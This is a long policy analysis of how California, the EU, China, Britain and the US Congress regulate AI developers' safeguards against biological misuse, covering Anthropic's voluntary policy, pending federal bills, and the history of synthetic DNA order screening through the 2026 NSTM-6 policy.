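Anthropic has a voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet its legal obligations. The two are separate partly because they address harms of different scale. In a footnote to the voluntary policy, Anthropic declines to adopt any statutory definition of catastrophic risk and uses the term for the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that injured 60 people would meet SB 53's definition but not Anthropic's.

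Anthropic's voluntary policy and its compliance framework also cover different subjects. Anthropic dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the voluntary policy in February 2026, but SB 53 covers them, so the compliance framework must too. A single document would have to satisfy every legislature as well as the company's own safety staff, and would probably become long and dull.

Keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal framework also lets Anthropic set ambitious goals with less risk of being sued for missing them. SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". In 2024 Anthropic admitted finishing one set of tests three days late under its voluntary policy. If that policy had been its legal framework under SB 53, the delay could have led to a penalty, and the company's lawyers would have had a good reason to remove deadlines from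 it.

The disadvantage is that a reader can easily mistake a voluntary promise for an enforceable one. If Anthropic weakened a biological safeguard that appeared only in the voluntary policy, SB 53's 30-day publication rule might not apply. An attorney general could argue that the policy also meets the statutory definition of a framework, which is broad enough to include most written procedures for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic would reply that it had clearly stated which document was its statutory framework and which was voluntary.

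SB 53's ban on misleading statements applies more widely. It covers anything a developer says about catastrophic risk or its management of that risk, including in the voluntary policy. Williams and Freund also find that the information in Anthropic's Risk Reports is broadly consistent with what companies are expected to tell California about internal use, although Anthropic publishes its reports and California keeps the summaries it receives confidential.

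### Proposals to let states judge the safeguards

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, including through biological weapons. New York's RAISE Act originally contained a similar ban, but an amendment removed it. Under either ban, the state's attorney general could have argued that a release was unreasonably risky because the developer had replaced real-time blocking with later monitoring.

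Newsom now favours stronger rules. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented recommendations that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing during training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The recommendations are not yet binding. Newsom has already signed two related laws, which establish a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and create a register of AI auditors. California's attorney general and a state senator have since introduced a bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026).

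Anthropic supports part of this idea in its own policy, arguing that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether each case is adequate. No state law now gives anyone the power to decide whether a safety case is adequate.

Ziosi and colleagues' concern about acting too early is a good reason not to write today's biological tests into a statute, but a weaker reason to avoid every minimum standard. If a developer promises biological filters, a law could require them to cover every route into the model, including contractor platforms, and legislators would not have to predict how AI will develop to write it. Congress could still override the state laws, and SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government.

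### The European Union's power over safeguards

The EU's AI Act already lets a regulator object to a weak safeguard. It places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning models whose advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety or society. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models trained with less computing. These duties apply regardless of the company's revenue, and they still apply if it releases the model with open weights.

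Developers of such models must test them, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft. These duties are binding, but the Act says little about biology. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

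Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks, one of which is that a model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents. This risk covers models that make it significantly easier for malicious people to obtain or use such weapons, including novices, and models that could make an attack significantly worse, for example by helping an expert team develop a more dangerous weapon. Each company defines its own capability tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable. If a model's risk exceeds that level, the company has promised not to go ahead until it has reduced the risk.

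The developer in the example would have to send its revised framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it and explain the change. The Office, which is the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could demand documents and evaluate the model. If the Office found serious grounds for concern about a systemic risk, the Commission could require stronger safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the EU market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with sales of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

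The Code also covers incidents that the American laws do not. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. In California, the theft of a model that could help make a biological weapon must be reported as a theft only if it leads to death or injury.

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence of how firmly it will use them. It may hesitate to withdraw a model that millions of Europeans use at work. But it could tell a company that its biological filter is inadequate, which a state attorney general cannot do.

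### The EU's gap for biological AI tools

The Act's extra duties apply only to general-purpose models, meaning those that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It is unclear whether protein models meet this test. ESM3, for example, can predict a protein's structure, suggest its function and generate a new sequence. These might count as three distinct tasks or all as protein modelling.

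The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. As a rough test, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 meets the computing threshold, but it generates proteins, not language, images or video. The guidelines also give examples of large models that are too narrow to count, including models for playing chess and for simulating weather or physical systems.

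*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* argues that ESM3 should nevertheless qualify. The Act's text offers some support. Its criteria for designating a model with systemic risk mention biological sequences as a type of input or output, so legislators evidently thought that a model handling such data might qualify. The guidelines also allow exceptions for a model that fails the rough test but is still general enough.

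Even then, the Commission would have to designate ESM3 individually, because its training used about a tenth of the computing power that triggers the presumption of systemic risk. The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which could cover many university tools. A company selling a protein model to drug manufacturers would find it harder to rely on that exemption.

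The AI Office can therefore decide case by case, and it does not appear to have ruled publicly on ESM3 or any other biological model. An explicit rule would be better than leaving each developer to guess. The rule could use the capability tests that Pannu and colleagues recommend, since a low computing threshold alone would also cover many harmless tools.

### China's binding rules and voluntary guidance

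China's Biosecurity Law imposes few obligations on a chatbot developer that does no biology. The country's binding AI rules come from other laws and regulations, mainly the 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register their algorithms.

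The measures prohibit content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, which presumably includes instructions for a biological attack. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. The measures do not set a biological capability threshold or require tests for uplift. They also exclude models that are not offered to the public, so a company could use a dangerous model internally without being subject to them.

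China addresses biological misuse more directly in guidance than in law. A national standards committee issued the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024 and updated it in 2025. The framework warns that AI could spread knowledge about biological and other weapons, and its first version recommends keeping sensitive data about such weapons out of training. In 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based consultancy, published a voluntary framework with thresholds for biological risk much like those of American companies.

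A Chinese developer that weakened its biological filter would not have to publish the justification that California requires, so outsiders would be less likely to learn why it made the change. But Chinese regulators have wide discretion over public AI services and could tell the developer to restore the filter.

### Britain's reliance on voluntary testing

The UK has no statute that requires AI developers to publish a safety framework or test for biological risk. Its AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, needs companies' agreement to access models before release. The government said in July 2024 that it would seek to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models.

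Binding British law is mostly about weapons and terrorism. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 bans developing and possessing biological agents for hostile purposes and, like its American counterpart, concerns physical agents. Section 54 of the Terrorism Act 2000 also covers information, making it an offence to provide instruction in making or using biological weapons. Unlike the American teaching offence, it does not require prosecutors to first prove that the teacher intended a crime, but defendants can argue that their purpose had nothing to do with assisting terrorism. An AI developer would have a strong defence on that basis, and Parliament probably did not have chatbots in mind.

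A British developer could therefore replace its real-time filter with later monitoring without telling the government, unless it had agreed to give notice. Google DeepMind, the country's best-known AI developer, has less freedom because its parent company is based in California and easily exceeds SB 53's revenue threshold. SB 53 therefore gives DeepMind's published safety promises more legal force than any British statute does.

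## Bills before the US Congress and the case for binding rules

A state attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its published promises about biology, but cannot order it to make better ones. Three bills in the US Congress would give the federal government more power over developers: the FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. As Hashim, Irwin and Ford explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

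None of them is close to becoming law. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to two House committees. Trahan has since published a revised version, but Obernolte has not formally joined it. Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Any bill that this Congress has not passed will lapse when it ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again in the next one.

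| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators working inside the companies |
| What a model needs before release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Compliance with government safety standards |
| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
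| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised text published; original in committee | Just introduced | Discussion draft with one Republican sponsor |

### How the FRONTIER Act would treat biological weapons

The July version of the FRONTIER Act is a detailed example of how a federal law might work. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and a similar definition of catastrophic risk. For biological weapons, that definition covers help that is "not otherwise publicly available", while the state laws cover "expert-level assistance", which is harder to define.

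The bill would also count any theft of model weights as a critical safety incident, whereas the state laws wait until somebody gets hurt.

The main duties would depend on both a company's revenue and its spending. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending is exempt from the main duties in California's SB 53, but under this bill it would have to publish a framework and pay for an annual audit. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would have further duties.

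Suppose again that a developer stops blocking dangerous biology answers in real time and only reads the conversations afterwards. California can require the company to publish the change. Under the July bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which could perhaps include real-time blocking. A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. The verifier could inspect unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the promises in the company's framework are good enough, whereas an ordinary auditor checks whether the company keeps them.

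The verifier's standard is surprisingly generous, because safeguards count as adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model that speeds up cancer research has enormous benefits, so it might pass with a mediocre biological filter even if a much better one would cost little. The developer also chooses and pays the verifier. Evidently because of the danger this creates, the bill requires Congress's audit office to report every year on how independent the verifiers are.

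A verifier could not stop a release by itself. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and the Secretary could renew a final order only with a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. This procedure is much more orderly than the letter that took Anthropic's models offline in June. But biological risk may not fit the word "imminent". A model that gives novices real help is dangerous for as long as people can use it, and nobody can predict when someone will use it to cause harm. The bill's definition also includes "present" risks, which the Secretary's lawyers could use to argue that such a model is covered.

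The penalties are larger than those in state laws. A company could pay up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the ordinary rules, and could pay $10 million a day for defying an emergency order.

Critics found several gaps in the July bill. ARI objected that it gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation, although California already protects some of them. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists the new Under Secretary's many jobs, including licensing verifiers, reviewing incident reports and setting fees, and argues that the bill does too little to set up an office that could do them. The Under Secretary could also raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. For biosecurity, the power to lower them matters more, because developers keep getting more ability out of the same amount of computing,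 so a model below the threshold may eventually match the biological skills of today's frontier models.

Hashim and colleagues call the revised version the least prescriptive of the three bills. It has no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave a great deal to the verifiers.

### Approval before release and evaluators inside the company

The MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This changes who has to act when the evidence is unclear, as it often is for biological risk. The July FRONTIER Act would let a company release a model in Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity" unless the Secretary made a case against it, while under a licensing law the company would have to hold the model back until someone was willing to approve it.

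Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect put the Trump administration's existing practice into law. When OpenAI was ready to release GPT-5.6, the government asked it to begin with a small group of trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed. The government gave its approval in July, which the Center for American Progress describes as formalising government approval for frontier releases. No statute required OpenAI to wait, and a refusal would have tested how much power the government had. Under a licensing requirement, a company would have a legal duty to wait for approval and could challenge the government's decision.

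Under the SAFE AI Act, government testers would work inside AI companies and examine models before the companies used them internally or released them. The standards would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that succeeded the US AI Safety Institute. The Act's effect on biological risk would therefore depend on what standards CAISI wrote and whom it could hire. A government tester working inside Anthropic might have noticed sooner that the company's contractor platforms had no biological filters.

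The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. An AI agent that breaks into a hospital's computers easily fits this description, but a chatbot that explains a procedure to someone who then makes a pathogen fits it much less well, because that person carries out the attack. The victims might still have to rely on negligence law, under which duty and causation are difficult to establish. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that negotiators of a different Senate draft wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies, which could spare victims from having to prove that one exists. That draft would also have overridden state AI laws, and Hashim and colleagues do not count it among the serious bills now under consideration.

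The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents the SAFE AI Act as a federal minimum that states can exceed. Maloy, the Republican sponsor, argues that companies should show they have "done their homework" before wide release. The draft's weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months, which means September 2028 if Congress passed the bill in March 2027. The July FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write its most important rules, which is faster but perhaps optimistic because the office does not exist yet. A licensing law has the same problem, because it also needs a working office before companies can apply for licences.

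None of this would do much about specialised biological tools. The July FRONTIER Act uses the same computing threshold as the state laws, so it would also miss ESM3. A 2024 Senate bill (text on GovInfo) proposed an AI Safety Review Office and cited warnings from defence and intelligence officials that advanced AI could enable biological weapons. It did not pass either.

### Bills on biological data and threat assessment

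Several other bills cover biology in more detail but would not bind AI developers. The AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act (S. 4069) would set standards for biological data so that developers could more easily train models on it. Legis1 (2026), summarising a report by the Congressional Research Service, describes S. 4363 as adding the risks of engineering biology to the government's biodefence threat assessment, and S. 3952 as putting support for AI innovation ahead of reducing risk.

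The Web of Biological Data Act takes up an idea from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, an advisory body that Congress created. In 2025 the commission recommended a single point of entry where researchers could find high-quality biological data. The Scale Biology Act appears to have a similar aim, to promote American biology rather than regulate AI models.

| Bill | Main subject | Would it bind AI developers? |
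|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Safety of frontier models | Yes, if their models and businesses are large enough |
| AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act | Format and quality of biological data | No |
| Web of Biological Data Act | Access to biological data | No, though access could come with conditions |
| Scale Biology Act | Promotion of biology | Apparently not |
| S. 4363 | Government threat assessment | No |

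Better data would help a scientist design a vaccine, but it could also help someone who intends harm. Congress could therefore end up making biological AI tools more capable before it has required anyone to test them. It could also use the data as leverage. Developers who want a government collection badly enough may accept safety conditions in return, much as universities do for grants, although a developer with plenty of its own data could decline.

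The threat assessment in S. 4363 could give legislators the better evidence they need, but the government would produce it only every two years, which is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

Bills on screening synthetic DNA orders, including S. 3741, H.R. 10197 and H.R. 3029, would place their main duties on the DNA supply chain rather than on AI developers.

### Why Congress has not passed a bill

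A House subcommittee on oversight held a hearing on AI and biosecurity in December 2025. Its chairman, the physician John Joyce, said the government must keep assessing whether existing safeguards were adequate. One witness was Pannu, whose proposal for testing pandemic capabilities appeared earlier. When a congressman asked what else Congress should do, Pannu suggested a law requiring DNA screening and an inquiry into the White House's overdue research policy. Other members asked how AI could detect threats, and another witness, McKnight, described software that estimates whether someone has engineered an organism. The selected exchanges in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *O&I Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI and Biotechnology* (2025) include no discussion of requiring AI developers to test their models.

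This is partly because AI and biology belong to different committees. The original FRONTIER Act went to Energy and Commerce and to Science, Space, and Technology, and either can hold it up. A bill that also covered farm pathogens, military research or intelligence would go to still more committees. A narrow bill moves more easily. In June the House Science Committee advanced Obernolte's proposal to give CAISI a basis in statute, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The proposal would make the office harder to abolish but would not by itself require developers to do anything.

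A bill that clears committee must still reach the floor. Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) records an appeal to the House leadership that same week. Safety bills also compete with many others for time. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes bills on copyright in training data and on fraudulent advertisements, which voters may find easier to understand than a protein model.

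The Congressional Research Service report that Legis1 summarises found that no agency has clear authority over the area where AI, biological research and synthetic biology meet. The health department has expertise in pathogens, Commerce has CAISI and export controls, and the White House science office writes research policy. Senators have disagreed about which department should lead. A 2025 bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made developers submit powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. That department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and is used to classified work, but it has no general power over commercial software.

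Congress has been unsure who in the administration is responsible for what. In the Office of Sen. Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), senators asked which officials decide whether a company may release or export a model. They named seven bodies that might be involved, from the National Security Agency to the White House science office, and also asked about "other relevant agencies".

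The longest fight has been over federal preemption, in which a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. AI companies like preemption because they would rather follow one set of rules than 50, while opponents fear that Congress will replace working laws with weak ones. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for a national framework to replace them. A draft by Obernolte and Trahan in June 2026 would have suspended state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers the reaction). The July FRONTIER Act went further in that it had no three-year limit. It would have barred states from imposing new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its summary named the California, New York and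 Illinois laws as targets.

All three current bills leave stronger state laws in place. Hashim and colleagues consider this a remarkable change in what is politically acceptable. Keeping those laws may win over state officials and many Democrats, but it removes the part of the bargain that the White House and much of the industry wanted most.

The White House has preferred to act without Congress. It negotiates releases with individual companies, and its new task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". The president can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Informal control also makes a statute look less urgent to legislators who trust this administration, though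 legislators who do not trust it, or are unsure what the next one will do, have a good reason to want the power written into law.

These delays are made worse by the pace of the technology, which quickly puts both the evidence and the tests out of date. Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the FRONTIER Act would help because licensed verifiers could change their methods as models and best practices change, while Congress would only have to settle who may be a verifier and when the government can step in. This is sensible as long as the verifiers know some biology, since a firm that is excellent at computer security might know little about what a virologist would find alarming.

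### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI published its own plan for a federal law in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the plan provision by provision. OpenAI proposed mandatory federal testing but no government power to block a release, so it could have launched a model even after officials learned that the model was good at helping people make a virus. By September OpenAI was publicly calling for mandatory rules. At the end of November its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, went further and called for common standards to keep people in control of AI.

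In June, Anthropic also set out a framework of government obligations for frontier developers that covered biological weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed more in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. His proposal resembles the SAFE AI Act more than the other bills, and it partly addresses Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic had not pressed hard enough for regulation.

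Blocking training would go considerably further than blocking release. It could prevent a developer from ever creating a model with dangerous biological abilities, so there would be no weights to steal. But a regulator would have to predict those abilities before it could test them, and such predictions are not very reliable.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the companies' requests in September and argued that the law should require all of them to have independent monitors. Such a law would ease the collective action problem that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause.

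Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that suit itself. A safety department and an outside verifier cost roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a billion, so they burden the smaller company more. A licensing office might also be slow, and a company already selling a popular model can more easily wait. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection that audits and data-sharing could endanger entrepreneurs' trade secrets.

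The July FRONTIER Act dealt with much of this by requiring verifiers only for companies that had spent at least $10 billion, so no start-up would need one. The subtler danger is that the bill directed developers to base their frameworks on widely accepted industry practice, and the largest companies establish that practice. If they all decided that monitoring conversations afterwards was enough, a verifier might find it hard to disagree.

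A rule can be good even if a company benefits from it. Aircraft makers, for example, benefit from public confidence in air safety. But the usual remedy of exempting small firms is less attractive in biology, because a small company or a university group can build a powerful biological tool. Exempting such a group to spare it expensive paperwork also leaves its model untested.

### Mandatory tests for biological models

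In August 2024, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues argued in *AI and biosecurity*, published in *Science*, that voluntary commitments to evaluate biological models are important but not enough on their own. They proposed that national governments pass laws to stop advanced biological models from contributing substantially to large-scale harm, such as a new or enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic.

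Under their plan, experts would first develop tests that developers must run before releasing a model, using safe substitutes for dangerous work. Officials could then use the results to decide how widely the developer may share the model. The rules would begin with models trained with very large amounts of computing power and biological data, or on especially sensitive data that few people can obtain. Most academic tools would be exempt. The proposal has a narrower subject than the frontier bills but could cover models they miss, because its criteria include training data as well as computing power.

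One objection to binding rules is that governments should understand what these models can do before regulating them. Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR gene editing, said in June 2026 that biology remains complex and that chatbots were not producing genuinely new ideas. Legis1 adds that somebody still has to make and test whatever an AI designs. Another objection is practical: a law cannot sensibly require a test that does not yet exist. A premature mandate might produce many reports of models passing poor tests.

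This is a strong argument against fixing a pass mark now, but a weaker one against requiring any evaluation. Developers hold the models and often the relevant data, so governments will struggle to understand the models' capabilities without their help. A law could begin by requiring a small number of developers to share what they know and let officials run new tests as scientists develop them. If the results were reassuring, the law would have imposed little burden. Waiting to find out is riskier, because a developer may release a model's weights in the meantime.

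Another reply is that scientists can supervise themselves better than legislators can. In March 2024 more than 90 protein designers published a set of voluntary commitments, which included buying DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders. They thought the benefits of their current tools far outweighed the potential for harm. Scientists understand the details of the work, can change their norms in weeks and can persuade colleagues in countries where American law does not apply. A national law might simply encourage a nervous researcher to publish a model from another country.

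History gives this view some support. In 1974 biologists agreed to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the following year they met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume them safely. The arrangement held up well, partly because the US government soon turned it into guidelines for everyone who received its research money. Most of the people doing such work needed that money, and the government could cut off the grants of those who broke the guidelines.

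A frontier developer has no comparable dependence, and a small company that sells a protein model to drug manufacturers may have none either. Voluntary commitments also attract people already inclined to be careful. The 90 protein designers who promised to use responsible suppliers were probably never the customers who worried biosecurity experts.

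## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

AI companies and legislators have both turned to synthesis screening for two reasons. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone until somebody makes the molecule, which usually means ordering it from a company. DNA suppliers also deal with both careful and dangerous customers, so they can check people whom a voluntary pledge does not reach. A supplier can screen an order without knowing whether the design came from a frontier model, an open-weight model or a textbook. Hopkins reports that researchers still regard synthesis as the main point at which to intercept misuse, even though AI can now help with nearly every stage of developing a biological weapon.

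### What a supplier does with an order

Screening usually starts with software that compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, first as DNA and then as the protein it would produce. The protein comparison can find similarities that the DNA comparison misses, as Kato, Ndudzo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. The software flags any "sequence of concern", which roughly means a stretch of DNA or RNA that contributes to disease or toxicity. AI-designed sequences can be harder to detect because the software looks for resemblance to known dangers, though developers have already improved some screening tools in response.

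The supplier also checks the customer. For an ordinary order, this may mean confirming the customer's name, institution and address, and checking government lists of banned buyers. ASPR's *SynNA Companion Guide*, which accompanies federal guidance from 2023, recommends checking that the customer has a legitimate need if the order contains a sequence of concern, or if the customer wants a benchtop synthesizer that could make one. This check should be easy to pass for a vaccine researcher at a well-known university and harder for a customer whose stated project has nothing to do with their job.

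A human expert then reviews the flagged orders. Under a protocol that five suppliers announced in 2009, the expert could accept the order, accept it after further checks on the customer, or reject it. If the supplier still has doubts, it can refuse the order and report it to the FBI. Epstein and colleagues note that companies find this step difficult because their customers expect them to protect valuable designs.

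Finally, the supplier keeps records, which can help investigators trace an order that passed screening, including one that looked harmless by itself. Federal guidance in 2010 recommended keeping them for eight years because prosecutors have that long to charge someone with possessing a biological agent without a peaceful purpose.

It is hard to tell how well screening works. In 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that 36 of 38 suppliers were willing to fill disguised orders related to the 1918 influenza virus. An industry group called the study misleading because the suppliers knew the orders came from prominent MIT laboratories and were right to approve them. That reply is reasonable, but a test with a trustworthy customer cannot show how the suppliers would have treated an impostor.

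### From voluntary screening to a funding condition

American suppliers began screening before the government asked them to. Blue Heron Biotech was among the first. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it tested software that compared orders with the genomes of select agents.

In 2004 Congress made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime punishable by 25 years to life in prison, which gave suppliers another reason to organise. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the smallpox vaccine, and suppliers worried that they could help commit a serious crime by filling an innocent order. In 2006 a *Guardian* reporter used an invented company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA, which arrived at a house in London. The reporter had taken scientific advice to make the piece as harmless as possible. That summer seven companies formed a consortium, partly to lobby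 for sensible regulation before anything went wrong.

Suppliers soon disagreed about how much screening they could afford. In 2009 two of the largest proposed a fully automatic check against a preselected list of worrying sequences, which they would keep up to date. This would have been faster and cheaper than paying experts to review matches, but less thorough, and critics pointed out that many firms already did better. The two companies withdrew the proposal within months. In November 2009 five suppliers, including these two, founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose protocol kept human review.

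The health department's guidance followed in 2010. It was voluntary, even for scientists with federal grants, and focused on double-stranded DNA, the form in which suppliers sell whole genes. Suppliers were to detect dangerous stretches as short as 200 base pairs (200 letters of genetic code) within longer orders. A 2015 review by the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research centre, found that most suppliers complied. It also predicted that the rest would have a strong incentive to comply if the government required its grantees to buy only from suppliers that screened.

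The government took nine years to try this. Meanwhile, in 2018, Canadian scientists published a method for making horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA, which experts had thought infeasible. In 2023, the health department revised its guidance to cover RNA and single-stranded DNA, reduce the screening length to 50 nucleotides (single letters of DNA or RNA), and include makers of benchtop synthesizers. It also extended screening to dangerous sequences from organisms that are not on any official list.

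The White House's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) made screening a condition of federal research funding. The White House expected that other research funders might copy the requirement, which would have extended it beyond federal money without a new law. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes a plan for suppliers to screen sequences of at least 200 nucleotides from April 2025 and sequences of at least 50 from October 2026.

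The framework's main weakness was that suppliers vouched for themselves. President Biden had told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to work out how to verify suppliers' claims, and had told the Department of Homeland Security to develop stress tests. Neither had finished when President Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025. Executive Order 14292 cancelled the framework on 5 May, nine days after the first stage was due to begin.

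The replacement took 18 months. Epstein and colleagues heard from academics who did not know which rules applied in the meantime. Some thought the 2023 guidance was still in effect, and others thought the cancelled framework had already replaced it.

### The November 2026 policy

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the *2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, known as NSTM-6. Compliance is still a condition of federal funding, but suppliers can no longer simply vouch for themselves. Anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another grantee, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from certified "Adherent Suppliers". According to NTI, a supplier qualifies only if it screens every order of 50 or more nucleotides with a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records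 for at least eight years. The policy takes effect in phases and will be fully in force in October 2027.

NIST will do most of the work. It will write the standards for screening and customer checks, maintain the list of sequences of concern, and send test orders to see whether screeners and suppliers catch them. Verified screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report any concerns they cannot resolve.

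The 2024 framework covered the sale of benchtop DNA synthesisers, but NSTM-6 also requires them to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. A laboratory may use one offline only under limited conditions that NIST has checked.

Researchers who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against the whole institution, so a university has a strong reason to control where its laboratories buy synthetic DNA. The table compares the policy with its predecessors and with S. 3741, the main Senate bill on screening.

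| | 2010 guidance | 2024 framework | NSTM-6 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Nobody | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | Everyone who sells synthetic DNA, RNA or synthesis machines to US buyers |
| Shortest sequence to screen for | 200 base pairs | 200 nucleotides, then 50 | 50 nucleotides | Left to the Commerce Department |
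| Who checks the supplier | Nobody | The supplier | NIST | Auditors under a Commerce Department system |
| How long suppliers keep records | 8 years | At least 3 years | At least 8 years | Left to the Commerce Department |
| Main sanction | None | Terms of federal grants | Loss of funding, up to five years' exclusion | Damages of up to $750,000 |

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on coverage in *Science*, gives the reactions of three American specialists. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed the policy but worried about pieces of DNA shorter than the 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the benchtop rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many machines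 already in laboratories.

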